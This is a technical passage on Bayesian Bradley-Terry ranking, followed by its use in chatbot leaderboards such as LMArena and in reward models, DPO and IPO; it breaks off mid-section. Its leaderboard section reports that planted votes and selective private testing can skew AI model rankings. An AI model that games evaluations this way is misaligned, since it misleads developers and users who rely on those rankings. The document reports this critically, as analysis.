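Both methods add six imaginary comparisons, but the 1973 method pulls the answers' estimated strengths closer together. Under that method, each answer takes part in four of the six comparisons, and A loses once to B and once to C. With the fictitious opponent, each answer takes part in only two, and A's one loss is to an opponent that also loses once each to B and C. The difference grows as answers are added, because each new answer gives every existing answer two more comparisons under the 1973 method, while each answer still meets the fictitious opponent only twice.

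### Finding the posterior mode

Zermelo's procedure and Newman's faster version can find the mode from the combined results with a fictitious opponent, just as they can with the 1973 prior. The analyst only has to list the opponent as one more item.

Gamma priors require a small change to Zermelo's update:

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \frac{a - 1 + s_i}{b + \sum_{j\ne i} n_{ij}/(\pi_i+\pi_j)}.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ this is Zermelo's procedure, so A's odds would still go to infinity after the flipped vote. The analyst needs $a$ above 1 to keep the mode finite. For the normal prior, the mode maximises the log-likelihood minus a penalty of $\lambda_i^2/(2\sigma^2)$ for each item, where $\sigma$ is the prior's standard deviation. Fang and colleagues report that Leonard found this mode by Newton-Raphson, which repeatedly fits a parabola to the log posterior and moves to its peak.

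The mode is a single set of worths and gives no measure of uncertainty. Caron and Doucet tested whether this matters on 65,053 chess games among 8,631 players, using the first 95 months to predict results in the last five. A prior that penalised extreme worths improved the predictions, and averaging over the whole posterior improved them further.

### Drawing samples from the posterior

Monte Carlo methods avoid Davidson and Solomon's infinite series by drawing thousands of sets of worths from the posterior, which doesn't require calculating the constant $K$. The average of the draws approximates the posterior mean.

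Caron and Doucet used Gibbs sampling, which draws each unknown in turn while holding the others at their current values. The factors $(\pi_i+\pi_j)^{n_{ij}}$ in the denominator make this difficult because they tie the items together. Their solution was to add an invented variable for each pair. Imagine every comparison as a race in which each item arrives after a random time, and items with larger worths tend to arrive sooner. If the times have exponential distributions with rates $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$, item $i$ arrives first with probability $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The invented variable $Z_{ij}$ is the sum of the winning times over all $n_{ij}$ races. It separates the items because

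$$\frac{1}{(\pi_i+\pi_j)^{n_{ij}}} = \frac{1}{(n_{ij}-1)!}\int_0^\infty z^{\,n_{ij}-1}\,e^{-\pi_i z}\,e^{-\pi_j z}\,dz,$$

and for any fixed $z$ the integrand has one factor for $i$ and another for $j$. The sampler then takes these steps:

1. Start with any positive worths.
2. For each pair that judges have compared, draw $Z_{ij}$ from a gamma distribution with shape $n_{ij}$ and rate $\pi_i+\pi_j$.
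3. For each item, draw a new $\pi_i$ from a gamma distribution with shape $a+s_i$ and rate $b+\sum_j Z_{ij}$.
4. Record the worths divided by their total, and return to step 2.

The early draws depend on the starting point, so the analyst discards them. For the NASCAR data, Caron and Doucet ran 50,000 rounds and dropped the first 2,000.

The same sampler works for the 1973 prior. Treating the imaginary comparisons as data under a flat Dirichlet prior gives Davidson and Solomon's posterior, so the analyst sets $a = 1$, chooses any positive $b$ and uses the combined counts. In the bread example with one imaginary win each way per pair, step 2 uses a shape of 6 for every pair, and step 3 uses shapes of 11, 6 and 4 for A, B and C.

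With normal priors, the sampler uses a different invented variable, drawn for each comparison from a Pólya-Gamma distribution. Once these draws are fixed, the likelihood behaves like a normal one, so the sampler can draw all the log-worths together from a multivariate normal distribution that includes their correlations. *Comparative Judgement Modeling to Map Forced Marriage at Local Levels* reports that this was considerably more efficient than earlier algorithms for the same kind of problem. The sampler in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* also draws the prior's variance in every round, so the analyst does not have to fix the spread of the log-worths in advance.

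With general software, the analyst doesn't have to derive any of these steps. The bpcs package, by Mattos and Ramos, passes the model to Stan, a program that uses the slope of the log posterior to propose long moves through the space of possible worths. A user can add ties, order effects, explanatory variables or differences between judges by changing one argument. The drawback is computing time, although Mattos and Ramos expect most research problems to take minutes on a laptop. They expect several hours for one study with 7,035 images and about 120,000 comparisons.

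A sampler can also fail without an obvious error, so the user has to check it, usually by running several chains of draws from different starting points and seeing whether they agree. Mattos and Ramos ask for $\hat R$, a statistic that compares the chains, to be below 1.01. They also suggest at least 200 effective draws for estimating a mean, a count that adjusts for the similarity between successive draws. In their experience, when chains for these models disagree, the cause is usually a very large prior variance.

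### The probability that one item outranks another

The experimenter estimates the probability that B is better than C as the fraction of draws in which B's worth is larger than C's. If this happens in 3,000 of 4,000 independent draws, the estimate is 0.75, with a simulation error of about 0.007. She can also rank the items within each draw and report how often each one comes first.

This differs from the probability that B wins the next vote. In the earlier example of two items with a combined record of 5–1, the first item is better than the second with probability 120/128, or 0.94, but its chance of winning the next comparison is the posterior mean, 0.75. Someone who is nearly certain which of two answers is better should still expect many judges to choose the other.

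She should also compare items within each posterior draw, not by their separate intervals. Mattos and Ramos analysed preferences among five brands of frozen pizza. The 95 per cent interval for DiGiorno's log-worth runs from −2.30 to 3.03 and Kroger's from −2.97 to 2.39, so the two overlap almost completely. Yet DiGiorno's average rank is 1.65 and Kroger's is 4.84, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The intervals are wide because the votes give information only about the differences between log-worths. Only the prior limits how far all five can move up or down together, and this shared movement cancels when we subtract one log-worth from another.

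DiGiorno has the highest average log-worth, 0.33 against 0.24 for Red Baron, which corresponds to beating Red Baron about 52 per cent of the time. The package's table of win probabilities gives 48 per cent. The package simulates contests to get these figures, so the discrepancy is probably random error.

### Checking how much the prior matters

An experimenter who has chosen one prior should repeat the analysis with others that a sensible colleague might have chosen, and see whether her decision changes. For the bread example after the flipped vote, numerical integration gives:

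| Prior | A is better than B | B is better than C |
|---|---|---|
| One imaginary win each way per pair | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Normal log-worths, standard deviation 1 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Flat, worths adding up to one | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Normal log-worths, standard deviation 2 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

She can safely choose A under any of these priors. The evidence that B is better than C is weak under all of them, with odds between 3 to 1 and about 5 to 1. If a lot depends on second place, she should collect more votes on B and C before arguing about which prior is right.

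With enough data, she can also compare priors by how well they predict results left out of the fitting. Caron and Doucet did this for a range of values of $a$, predicting each NASCAR race from the earlier ones. She can also use the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the probabilities of the observed results under two priors. Whelan's 2018 talk *Bradley-Terry for College Hockey* uses Bayes factors to assess flat, normal and generalised logistic priors. The generalised logistic prior is the same as the fictitious opponent.

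### Which prior to use

The 1973 table is still a good choice when the list of items is short and fixed and the experimenter has opinions about particular pairs, because she can set her confidence separately for each pair.

If she has no such opinions and only wants to keep an unbeaten item from getting an infinite worth, the fictitious opponent is better. It works with ordinary maximum likelihood software, and its strength does not depend on the number of items. An independent normal prior has much the same effect, and some people will find a standard deviation easier to choose than a number of imaginary games.

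Normal priors are the natural choice when the model includes features of the items, differences between judges, or correlations between similar items. They also extend to models that allow for unreliable judges, though when a neural network computes the log-worths, its prior is harder to interpret. Gamma priors suit an analyst who wants a simple sampler she can program herself, particularly for rankings of many competitors at once, and who does not mind that these priors treat winning and losing differently.

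## Ranking AI models from pairwise votes

A public leaderboard of chatbots is close to the kind of experiment Davidson and Solomon had in mind. It ranks a finite list of chatbots, each with its own worth, from people's votes on which of two answers is better. The main difference is the number of votes. Estimating sensible worths from a taster's dozen judgements requires a prior, but a leaderboard can do without one if each chatbot is ranked only after it has a thousand votes. Bayesian methods are still useful when a new AI model has few votes, or when two models are too close to separate by votes alone.

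### How Arena turns votes into ratings

The best known of these leaderboards, run by Arena, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena. A visitor types a request, two anonymous AI models answer it side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and votes cast with the names visible don't count. In July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it also removed about 10 per cent of votes because they repeated very common prompts, and up to 4 per cent because users had tried to find out which model was answering.

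At first the site used the Elo system from chess. After a vote between A and B, A's rating $R_A$ changes by

$$K(y - E), \qquad E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

Here $y$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, $E$ is A's chance of winning under the current ratings, and $K$ sets the size of the step. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The formula for $E$ is the Bradley-Terry formula with worths of $10^{R/400}$. Elo processes the votes one at a time, however, so the result depends on their order. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) gives this as a reason to fit the Bradley-Terry model as well. Suppose A and B start level, $K$ is 32, and each wins five of ten votes. If A wins the first five and B the last five, B finishes 50 points ahead, while the reverse order leaves A ahead by the same margin.

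Giving recent games more influence makes sense in chess, where players improve and decline. But a released AI model normally stays the same, so an old vote is as informative as a new one. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once and gives A and B equal ratings whatever order the votes came in. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) attributes the growing use of Bradley-Terry ratings, especially after Chatbot Arena adopted them, to their stability and their assumption that a model's strength stays constant.

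The displayed ratings still look like chess ratings. If $R_i = 1000 + 400\log_{10}\pi_i$, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a gap of 100 points gives the higher-rated model a 64 per cent chance of winning. Arena describes the conversion as multiplying the fitted coefficients by 400 and adding 1,000, which matches this formula only if the coefficients are base-10 logarithms of the worths. If they were natural logarithms, a gap of 400 points would mean odds of only 2.7 to 1.

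### Intervals and ranks

Arena gives each rating a 95 per cent confidence interval. Until July 2025 it calculated these intervals with the bootstrap, which involves redrawing the votes at random many times, refitting the model each time and recording how much the ratings vary. It now uses a large-sample formula and reports that the two methods give very similar intervals.

Arena also changed its weighting so that each vote in a common match-up counts for less. If the weights made every pair count equally, the fit would rank the models by their average win rate against all the others, for the same reason that scores give the ranking in a balanced experiment. The new weights widened the intervals because the ratings now depend more on match-ups with few votes.

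LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announced the release of the ranking code, includes an example fitted to votes from 2025. These are three of its top ten models:

| | Rating | 95% interval | Possible ranks among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124.1 | 1117.6–1130.5 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 1093.3 | 1078.4–1108.3 | 2–8 |
| Grok 3 preview | 1071.3 | 1063.7–1078.9 | 3–10 |

The last column follows Arena's current rule for the "rank spread". A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above the given model's lower limit. Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap.

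### Adjusting for style and position

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or heavily formatted. To allow for this, Arena can add features of the answers to the fit:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\lambda_i - \lambda_j + \beta x)}}.$$

Here $x$ might be the difference in length between the two answers, and the votes determine $\beta$. If a model wins more often only because it writes more, $\beta$ accounts for that advantage, so it doesn't raise the model's rating. The adjustment treats length as having no merit of its own, so it may penalise a model whose longer answers are more helpful. In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes on search answers differently, and it returned to the ordinary fit for that leaderboard while it studied the effect.

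The most important change to the fit in 2026 came in May, when Arena began counting votes from a new source. Since March it had been turning 10 per cent of conversations with a single model into battles between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these battles favoured the model on the left, and also models from the same company as the one that had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term to the fit for each bias. The term for the left-hand bias is Davidson and Beaver's order effect, whose factor $\gamma$ becomes an added constant $\ln\gamma$ on the log-worth scale. The requests behind the new votes are also longer and harder, and more of them involve coding, so the ratings now reflect a somewhat different mix of questions.

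Some of Arena's newer rankings do not rely on a fresh human vote for each comparison. Its agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026, also uses signs such as retries and users' disapproval. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena introduced a ranking by reward models in July. These models are trained on past votes to score answers.

### How few votes can change the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. Because there are too many sets to try them all, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. They confirmed every change of leader they report this way, but a smaller set of votes might also change the leader.

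| Data | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

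On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. GPT-4-1106-preview had lost both votes, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets have the most influence because a vote moves a rating in proportion to how surprising the result is.

Removing one vote barely changes the rating of a model with thousands of votes, even if the result was an upset. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes, $p$ is its chance of winning each one, and $p(1-p)$ averages 0.2. Removing a loss where it had a 95 per cent chance of winning raises its log-worth by about 0.95/(5,000 × 0.2), which is a sixth of a rating point. The two leaders must therefore have been almost level. If the gap was a third of a point, with a standard error of five points, the probability that the model ranked first was really better was only 0.53, barely above even.

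Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. But it also compares only six models, and a wide gap between the top two would also make its ranking more robust. In some arenas, removing a small fraction of the votes also changed rankings based on intervals, so that the leading model was no longer alone at the top.

Deliberate manipulation is a separate risk. Huang and colleagues cite work by Min and co-authors, who found that a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top ranks.

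### Private tests and unequal exposure

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined which models Arena tested and how often, using data on two million battles and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions on the site in one month before releasing Llama 4.

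Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the chosen version is. If all 27 versions were equally good and each had 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, each rating would have a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest would be about 22 points too high on average. In practice the versions probably differ, so some of the winner's lead is real.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of the data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7 per cent. Companies can train on this data, and in one experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70 per cent raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. ArenaHard is a test set built from Arena-style prompts, so the gain on the live site could differ.

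They also found that Arena had retired 205 models without notice, while its official list of retired models contained only 47. A retired model gets no new votes, so its rating relative to newer models may depend on a few old opponents that are still active.

Several of the authors worked at Cohere, which had submitted its own models and thought Arena was showing them too rarely. Arena also has a commercial interest, since it sells evaluations to AI companies.

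In its FAQ, Arena defends private testing by saying that companies try many versions anyway and that its site lets the public take part. Its current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, meet some of the demands that Singh and colleagues made. Arena keeps a public list of retired models, and once it starts testing a publicly released model, it will publish the score. Since September 2025, it has also marked a model's score as preliminary if the votes came from anonymous tests before release, until enough new votes arrive. The new votes played no part in choosing the version, so they don't carry the 22-point exaggeration in the example.

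However, a company can still withdraw an unreleased model and keep its score private. Singh and colleagues wanted every score published and a strict limit on private versions, for example three at a time, but Arena sets no numerical limit.

Arena says that public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments, and that its weighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever those chances are. The weighting can correct for some match-ups being more common than others, but it can't supply votes between models that were never paired or change how much data each company receives. An earlier version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026), cited extra appearances for new and leading models as an example of an adjustment. The current version drops that example and restricts the leaderboard to companies' own foundation models that are available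 worldwide.

### Rating a new model with few votes

Huang and colleagues describe Arena's fit as maximum likelihood, with no prior. A reasonable prior can make a large difference when a model has few votes, but it would make little difference by the time Arena lists the model, which requires at least 1,000 votes.

Suppose a new model wins nine of its first ten votes, all against opponents with known ratings of 1,000. Its maximum likelihood rating is 1,382. An analyst who has seen most models fall within about 200 points of 1,000 might choose a normal prior centred there, with a standard deviation of 100 points. The posterior mode is then 1,128. If the model goes on to win 900 of 1,000 votes, the maximum likelihood rating stays at 1,382, but the posterior mode rises to 1,370.

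A site that used such a prior could publish a cautious early rating. The prior would also pull unusually high scores towards the average, which would reduce the exaggeration from choosing the best of 27 versions.

Smaller evaluations already use similar methods. *OSCAR* (2026) ranks six models from 1,689 human votes using a ridge penalty, which has the same effect as Leonard's normal prior on the log-worths. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) develops an explicitly Bayesian version that also estimates each rater's reliability. Two of its authors worked for a company whose services include such rankings.

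### The probability that one model is better

A posterior also gives the probability that one model is better than another, which checking whether their intervals overlap does not. In the *Arena-Rank* example, Grok 4 leads the Grok 3 preview by 22.1 points, and the variances of their ratings are 57.8 and 14.9. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is $\sqrt{57.8 + 14.9} = 8.5$ points. With a flat prior, the probability that Grok 4 is better is about 0.995.

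In the same example, an earlier preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks second, 4.5 points ahead of Grok 4, but the probability that it is the better model is only 0.66. Arena's rule treats both pairs as tied, although the evidence for a difference is much stronger for the first pair.

### A comparison of 72 ranking methods

In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) compared 72 ranking methods on tests with correct answers. Twenty reasoning models each attempted 30 questions from each of four mathematics competitions, 80 times per question. For the pairwise methods, a model beat another when only the first solved a question, and otherwise they tied. The reference ranking ordered models by their average accuracy over all attempts.

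Using all 80 attempts, most methods came close to that ranking, and Bradley-Terry matched it exactly on the hardest competition. Every pair of models had the same number of comparisons. In that case, if ties count as half a win each, Bradley-Terry must rank models by their total score, which increases with the number of correct answers. If the fit drops ties, some pairs have more decisive comparisons than others and the order can change. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about Arena, where match-ups are uneven and people vote on quality.

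The study's main result about priors concerns accuracy scores, not pairwise models. When each model had only one random attempt per question, Hariri and colleagues added its greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most likely next word, as prior evidence. This reduced the variance of the rankings by 16 to 52 per cent and gave the best agreement with the reference on three of the four competitions. But on all four combined, it lowered the agreement from 0.865 to 0.786, on a scale where 1 means the same order. The prior biased the rankings because some models did relatively better with greedy answers than with random ones.

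## Training a language model on pairwise judgements

A leaderboard ranks a fixed list of chatbots, but a company that wants to improve a chatbot must score individual answers, almost all of which are new and have no votes. Developers therefore fit a function that computes a score from an answer's text, then train the chatbot to write answers that score well.

### From a table of worths to a function

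Researchers call this function a reward model. If $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a response to it, the reward model gives a number $r(x, y)$, which takes the place of the log-worth:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a different source for the scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces the idea to Springall, who in 1973 wrote each log-worth as a weighted sum of the item's features. Today a neural network usually replaces the weighted sum. Developers often take the language model itself and add a final layer that outputs a single number.

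Chatbot Arena averaged more than 26,000 matches per chatbot, as Sun and colleagues point out, but a typical response in a reward model's training set appears in only one pair, as in HH-RLHF. A function shared across all responses can still learn from such data. If judges prefer answers about bread that name several possible causes, the function can learn to reward naming several causes, and it will also give a higher score to an answer about a squeaking bicycle that does so.

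The scale still has no fixed zero, and now the zero is arbitrary for each prompt separately. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged, and that this amount can differ between prompts. So if an answer to a prompt about bread scores 2 and an answer to a prompt about bicycles scores 1, that doesn't mean judges would prefer the bread answer. Sun and colleagues argue for also comparing responses to different prompts, which would supply that information.

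### The Bradley-Terry loss and one update

Suppose a judge prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, and let $d = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$ be the gap between their scores. The Bradley-Terry loss for this judgement is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it:

$$\ell = -\ln \sigma(d) = \ln(1 + e^{-d}).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the gap is zero, 0.13 when the winner is ahead by 2, and 2.13 when the winner is behind by 2. The sum of the losses over all judgements is the negative log-likelihood, so minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation, as in the original model.

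A network has too many weights for Zermelo's procedure, so developers use gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The derivative of $\ln\sigma(d)$ is $1 - \sigma(d)$, and the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the weights $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = -\bigl[1 - \sigma(d)\bigr]\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta r(x, y_w) - \nabla_\theta r(x, y_l)\bigr].$$

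The factor $1 - \sigma(d)$ is the probability that the model assigned to the wrong choice. A judgement therefore changes the weights a good deal if the model gave it a low probability, and barely at all if the model already predicted it with confidence.

We can calculate one update by hand with a very small reward model. It scores an answer about bread as $a$ times the number of causes the answer lists, plus $b$ times its length in hundreds of words. The starting weights are $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$, so the model favours long answers. A judge then prefers a 100-word answer that lists three causes to a 400-word answer that lists one.

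1. The scores are 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 for the winner and 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.3 for the loser, so the gap is −0.7.
2. The model gave the judge's choice a probability of $\sigma(-0.7) = 0.33$, and the loss is 1.10.
3. The winner has two more causes and 300 fewer words, so the feature differences are 2 and −3.
4. With a step size of 0.1, $a$ rises by 0.1 × 0.67 × 2 = 0.13 and $b$ falls by 0.1 × 0.67 × 3 = 0.20.
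5. The new weights are 0.23 and 0.10. The gap is now 0.17, the probability 0.54 and the loss 0.61.

Fang and colleagues observe that the Elo formula for chess ratings is the same kind of step. Elo gives each player a separate rating instead of using shared weights, so a chess result changes only two ratings, while this one vote about bread changes the score of every answer to every prompt.

### From video clips to chatbots

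*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this loss into modern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Some goals, such as a good backflip by a simulated robot, are hard to write down as a reward, though people can recognise them. The researchers therefore had contractors compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. Meanwhile, the robot practised using the current reward model, and the researchers kept refitting that model to all the comparisons so far. A clip's score was the sum of the predicted rewards at each moment in it.

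Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks, and needed about an hour of a person's time for novel behaviours such as the backflip. The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. If a contractor judged two clips equally good, the researchers counted half a vote for each. They left out pairs that the contractor could not compare.

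Ouyang and co-authors applied the method to language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. Each judge ranked several responses to the same prompt; Lambert puts the number between four and nine in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36.

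When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all these pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data: it learned the quirks of the training judgements and predicted new ones less well. In a ranking of nine, every response appears in eight pairs, so one shuffled pass trains the model on each response eight times. Ouyang and colleagues fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example and averaging their losses. This also took much less computation, because the network scored each response only once.

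Pairs taken from a ranking are not independent, so treating them as independent votes is an approximation that makes the data look more informative than they are. For three equally good responses, the three pair probabilities multiply to 1/8, but the true probability of any particular ranking is 1/6. These differ because independent votes could also form a cycle, which a ranking cannot contain.

Training on preferences is now only one part of turning a raw language model into a chatbot. Lambert describes three methods in current use. Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer questions in the expected format, preference tuning adjusts its style and other qualities that are hard to specify, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on tasks whose answers a program can check. Lambert says preference tuning improves capabilities by a smaller amount but is still essential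 to a strong model.

### The KL penalty

Once developers have a reward model, they train the chatbot to produce text that scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the chatbot as it was before preference training. Without the penalty, the chatbot may produce strange text that scores higher than it should, because the reward model is reliable only for text similar to what judges have seen. It may also give the same high-scoring answer every time.

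Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the chatbot gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q_0(y \mid x)$ the reference model's probability. (Papers on the subject usually write $\pi$ for these probabilities, but here that letter already stands for worths.) For each prompt, the aim is to maximise

$$\sum_y q(y \mid x)\, r(x, y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y q(y \mid x) \ln \frac{q(y \mid x)}{q_0(y \mid x)}.$$

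The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise, and a larger $\beta$ penalizes the difference more heavily.

The best possible chatbot under this objective has a simple formula. Define

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{q_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting $r = \beta\ln(q^*/q_0) + \beta\ln Z$ turns the objective into $\beta \ln Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $q$ from $q^*$. Only the second part depends on $q$, and it is smallest when $q = q^*$.

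Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give answer A or answer B, and judges prefer A three times in four, a gap of $\ln 3 = 1.10$. The trained model then gives A 75 per cent of the time with $\beta = 1$, 90 per cent with $\beta = 0.5$ and 63 per cent with $\beta = 2$.

The size of the score gaps matters because doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry model is not necessary, since a reward model only has to put responses in the right order and an ordinary classifier can learn to do that. The right order is enough if the developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. But with a KL penalty, two reward models that give the same order produce different chatbots if their gaps differ.

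The formula for $q^*$ looks like Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. However, $q^*$ is a distribution over responses, while Davidson and Solomon's prior is a distribution over how good the items are. The KL penalty does not keep the estimated scores finite.

### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning against a reward model is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning, which they called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. They solved the formula for $q^*$ for the reward:

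$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{q^*(y \mid x)}{q_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible text. This is where the Bradley-Terry assumption comes in. The model depends only on the difference between two scores, and $\beta\ln Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the chatbot's own probabilities and the reference model's:

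$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{q(y_w \mid x)}{q_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{q(y_l \mid x)}{q_0(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The cancellation would occur in Thurstone's model too, because it also depends only on a difference. The logistic curve determines the exact form of the loss.

As before, each update raises the probability of the winning response relative to the losing one, in proportion to how surprising the judgement was. At the start of training the chatbot equals the reference model, so every pair has a gap of zero and a loss of 0.69. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the expression in brackets is $\beta \ln 4$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this is 0.14, which gives the judgement a probability of only 0.53. To raise that probability to 0.9, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities must grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about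 3.5 billion. Small changes to the probabilities of many words can produce a factor this large, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters, and found it at least as effective as reinforcement learning with a reward model. Those models are small by current standards, but DPO's loss is still in use. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) describes DPO as a standard approach for training on a fixed collection of judged pairs. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the loss unchanged to study which pairs should go into training. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, compare seven methods in a table and class four of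 them as based on the Bradley-Terry model.

### When every winner is undefeated

If each response appears in only one pair, judged once, it has either one win or one loss. With a separate score for each response, Ford's condition fails for every pair, and the best-fitting gap between the two scores is infinite.

Scores can still grow without limit when a shared function computes them. If the network is flexible enough to score the winner above the loser in every training pair, doubling all its scores doubles every gap and lowers the loss on every pair. This can be repeated indefinitely, so the loss has no minimum at any finite weights. The growth stops only if some judgements contradict each other or the network is too simple to fit them all. In practice, developers limit the scores in several ways, which together serve the same purpose as the prior in Davidson and Solomon's method.

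A weight penalty adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. This is equivalent to finding the posterior mode under a normal prior on the weights, just as Leonard's normal prior penalises large log-worths. If the prior applied directly to the two scores in a pair, with a standard deviation of 1 for each, a single vote would produce a gap of 0.67, or a probability of 0.66. In a real network the penalty applies to millions of weights, and no developer could say what belief about the judges it corresponds to. Christiano and colleagues set its size by holding back some of the comparisons and adjusting the penalty until the loss on these was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training data.

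Early stopping means ending training before the scores grow too far apart. If one pair has free scores that start equal, and each score moves with a step size of 0.1, the gap between them is 0.8 after ten updates, 2.9 after a hundred and 5.3 after a thousand. The gap keeps growing, but more and more slowly, so choosing the number of updates has much the same effect as choosing the strength of a prior centred on the starting point. Ouyang and colleagues report that their reward model tended to overfit after one pass through the data.

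### Near-certain preferences and IPO

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the KL penalty does not protect the chatbot from the most overconfident scores. By the formula for $q^*$, the odds that the trained model gives A rather than B are the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{d/\beta}$, where $d$ is A's score minus B's. If $d$ is infinite, the trained model never gives B, however large $\beta$ is.

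A single vote for A looks the same whether every judge prefers A or only 80 per cent do. A language model fitted optimally to that vote will never produce B, which is reasonable in the first case but not in the second.

Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback avoids this problem because its reward model never fits the data perfectly. Weight penalties and similar measures keep the scores finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training.

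Azar and colleagues trained a very small model to choose among three options, using three votes: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. With DPO, the model ended up choosing A every time, for every value of $\beta$ they tried. The options were symbols with no text, and the model trained on the three votes for 18,000 steps. A developer who goes through a large set of judgements once or twice stops much earlier, and Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can limit the problem. Their experiment shows what DPO tends towards with long training, but not how close a real chatbot gets to that result.

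Their alternative, IPO, drops the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of winning, on which a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 counts as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.67. IPO maximises the probability of winning itself, which cannot exceed one, minus the same KL penalty. For each judged pair, let

$$h = \ln \frac{q(y_w \mid x)}{q_0(y_w \mid x)} - \ln \frac{q(y_l \mid x)}{q_0(y_l \mid x)}.$$

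The loss is then

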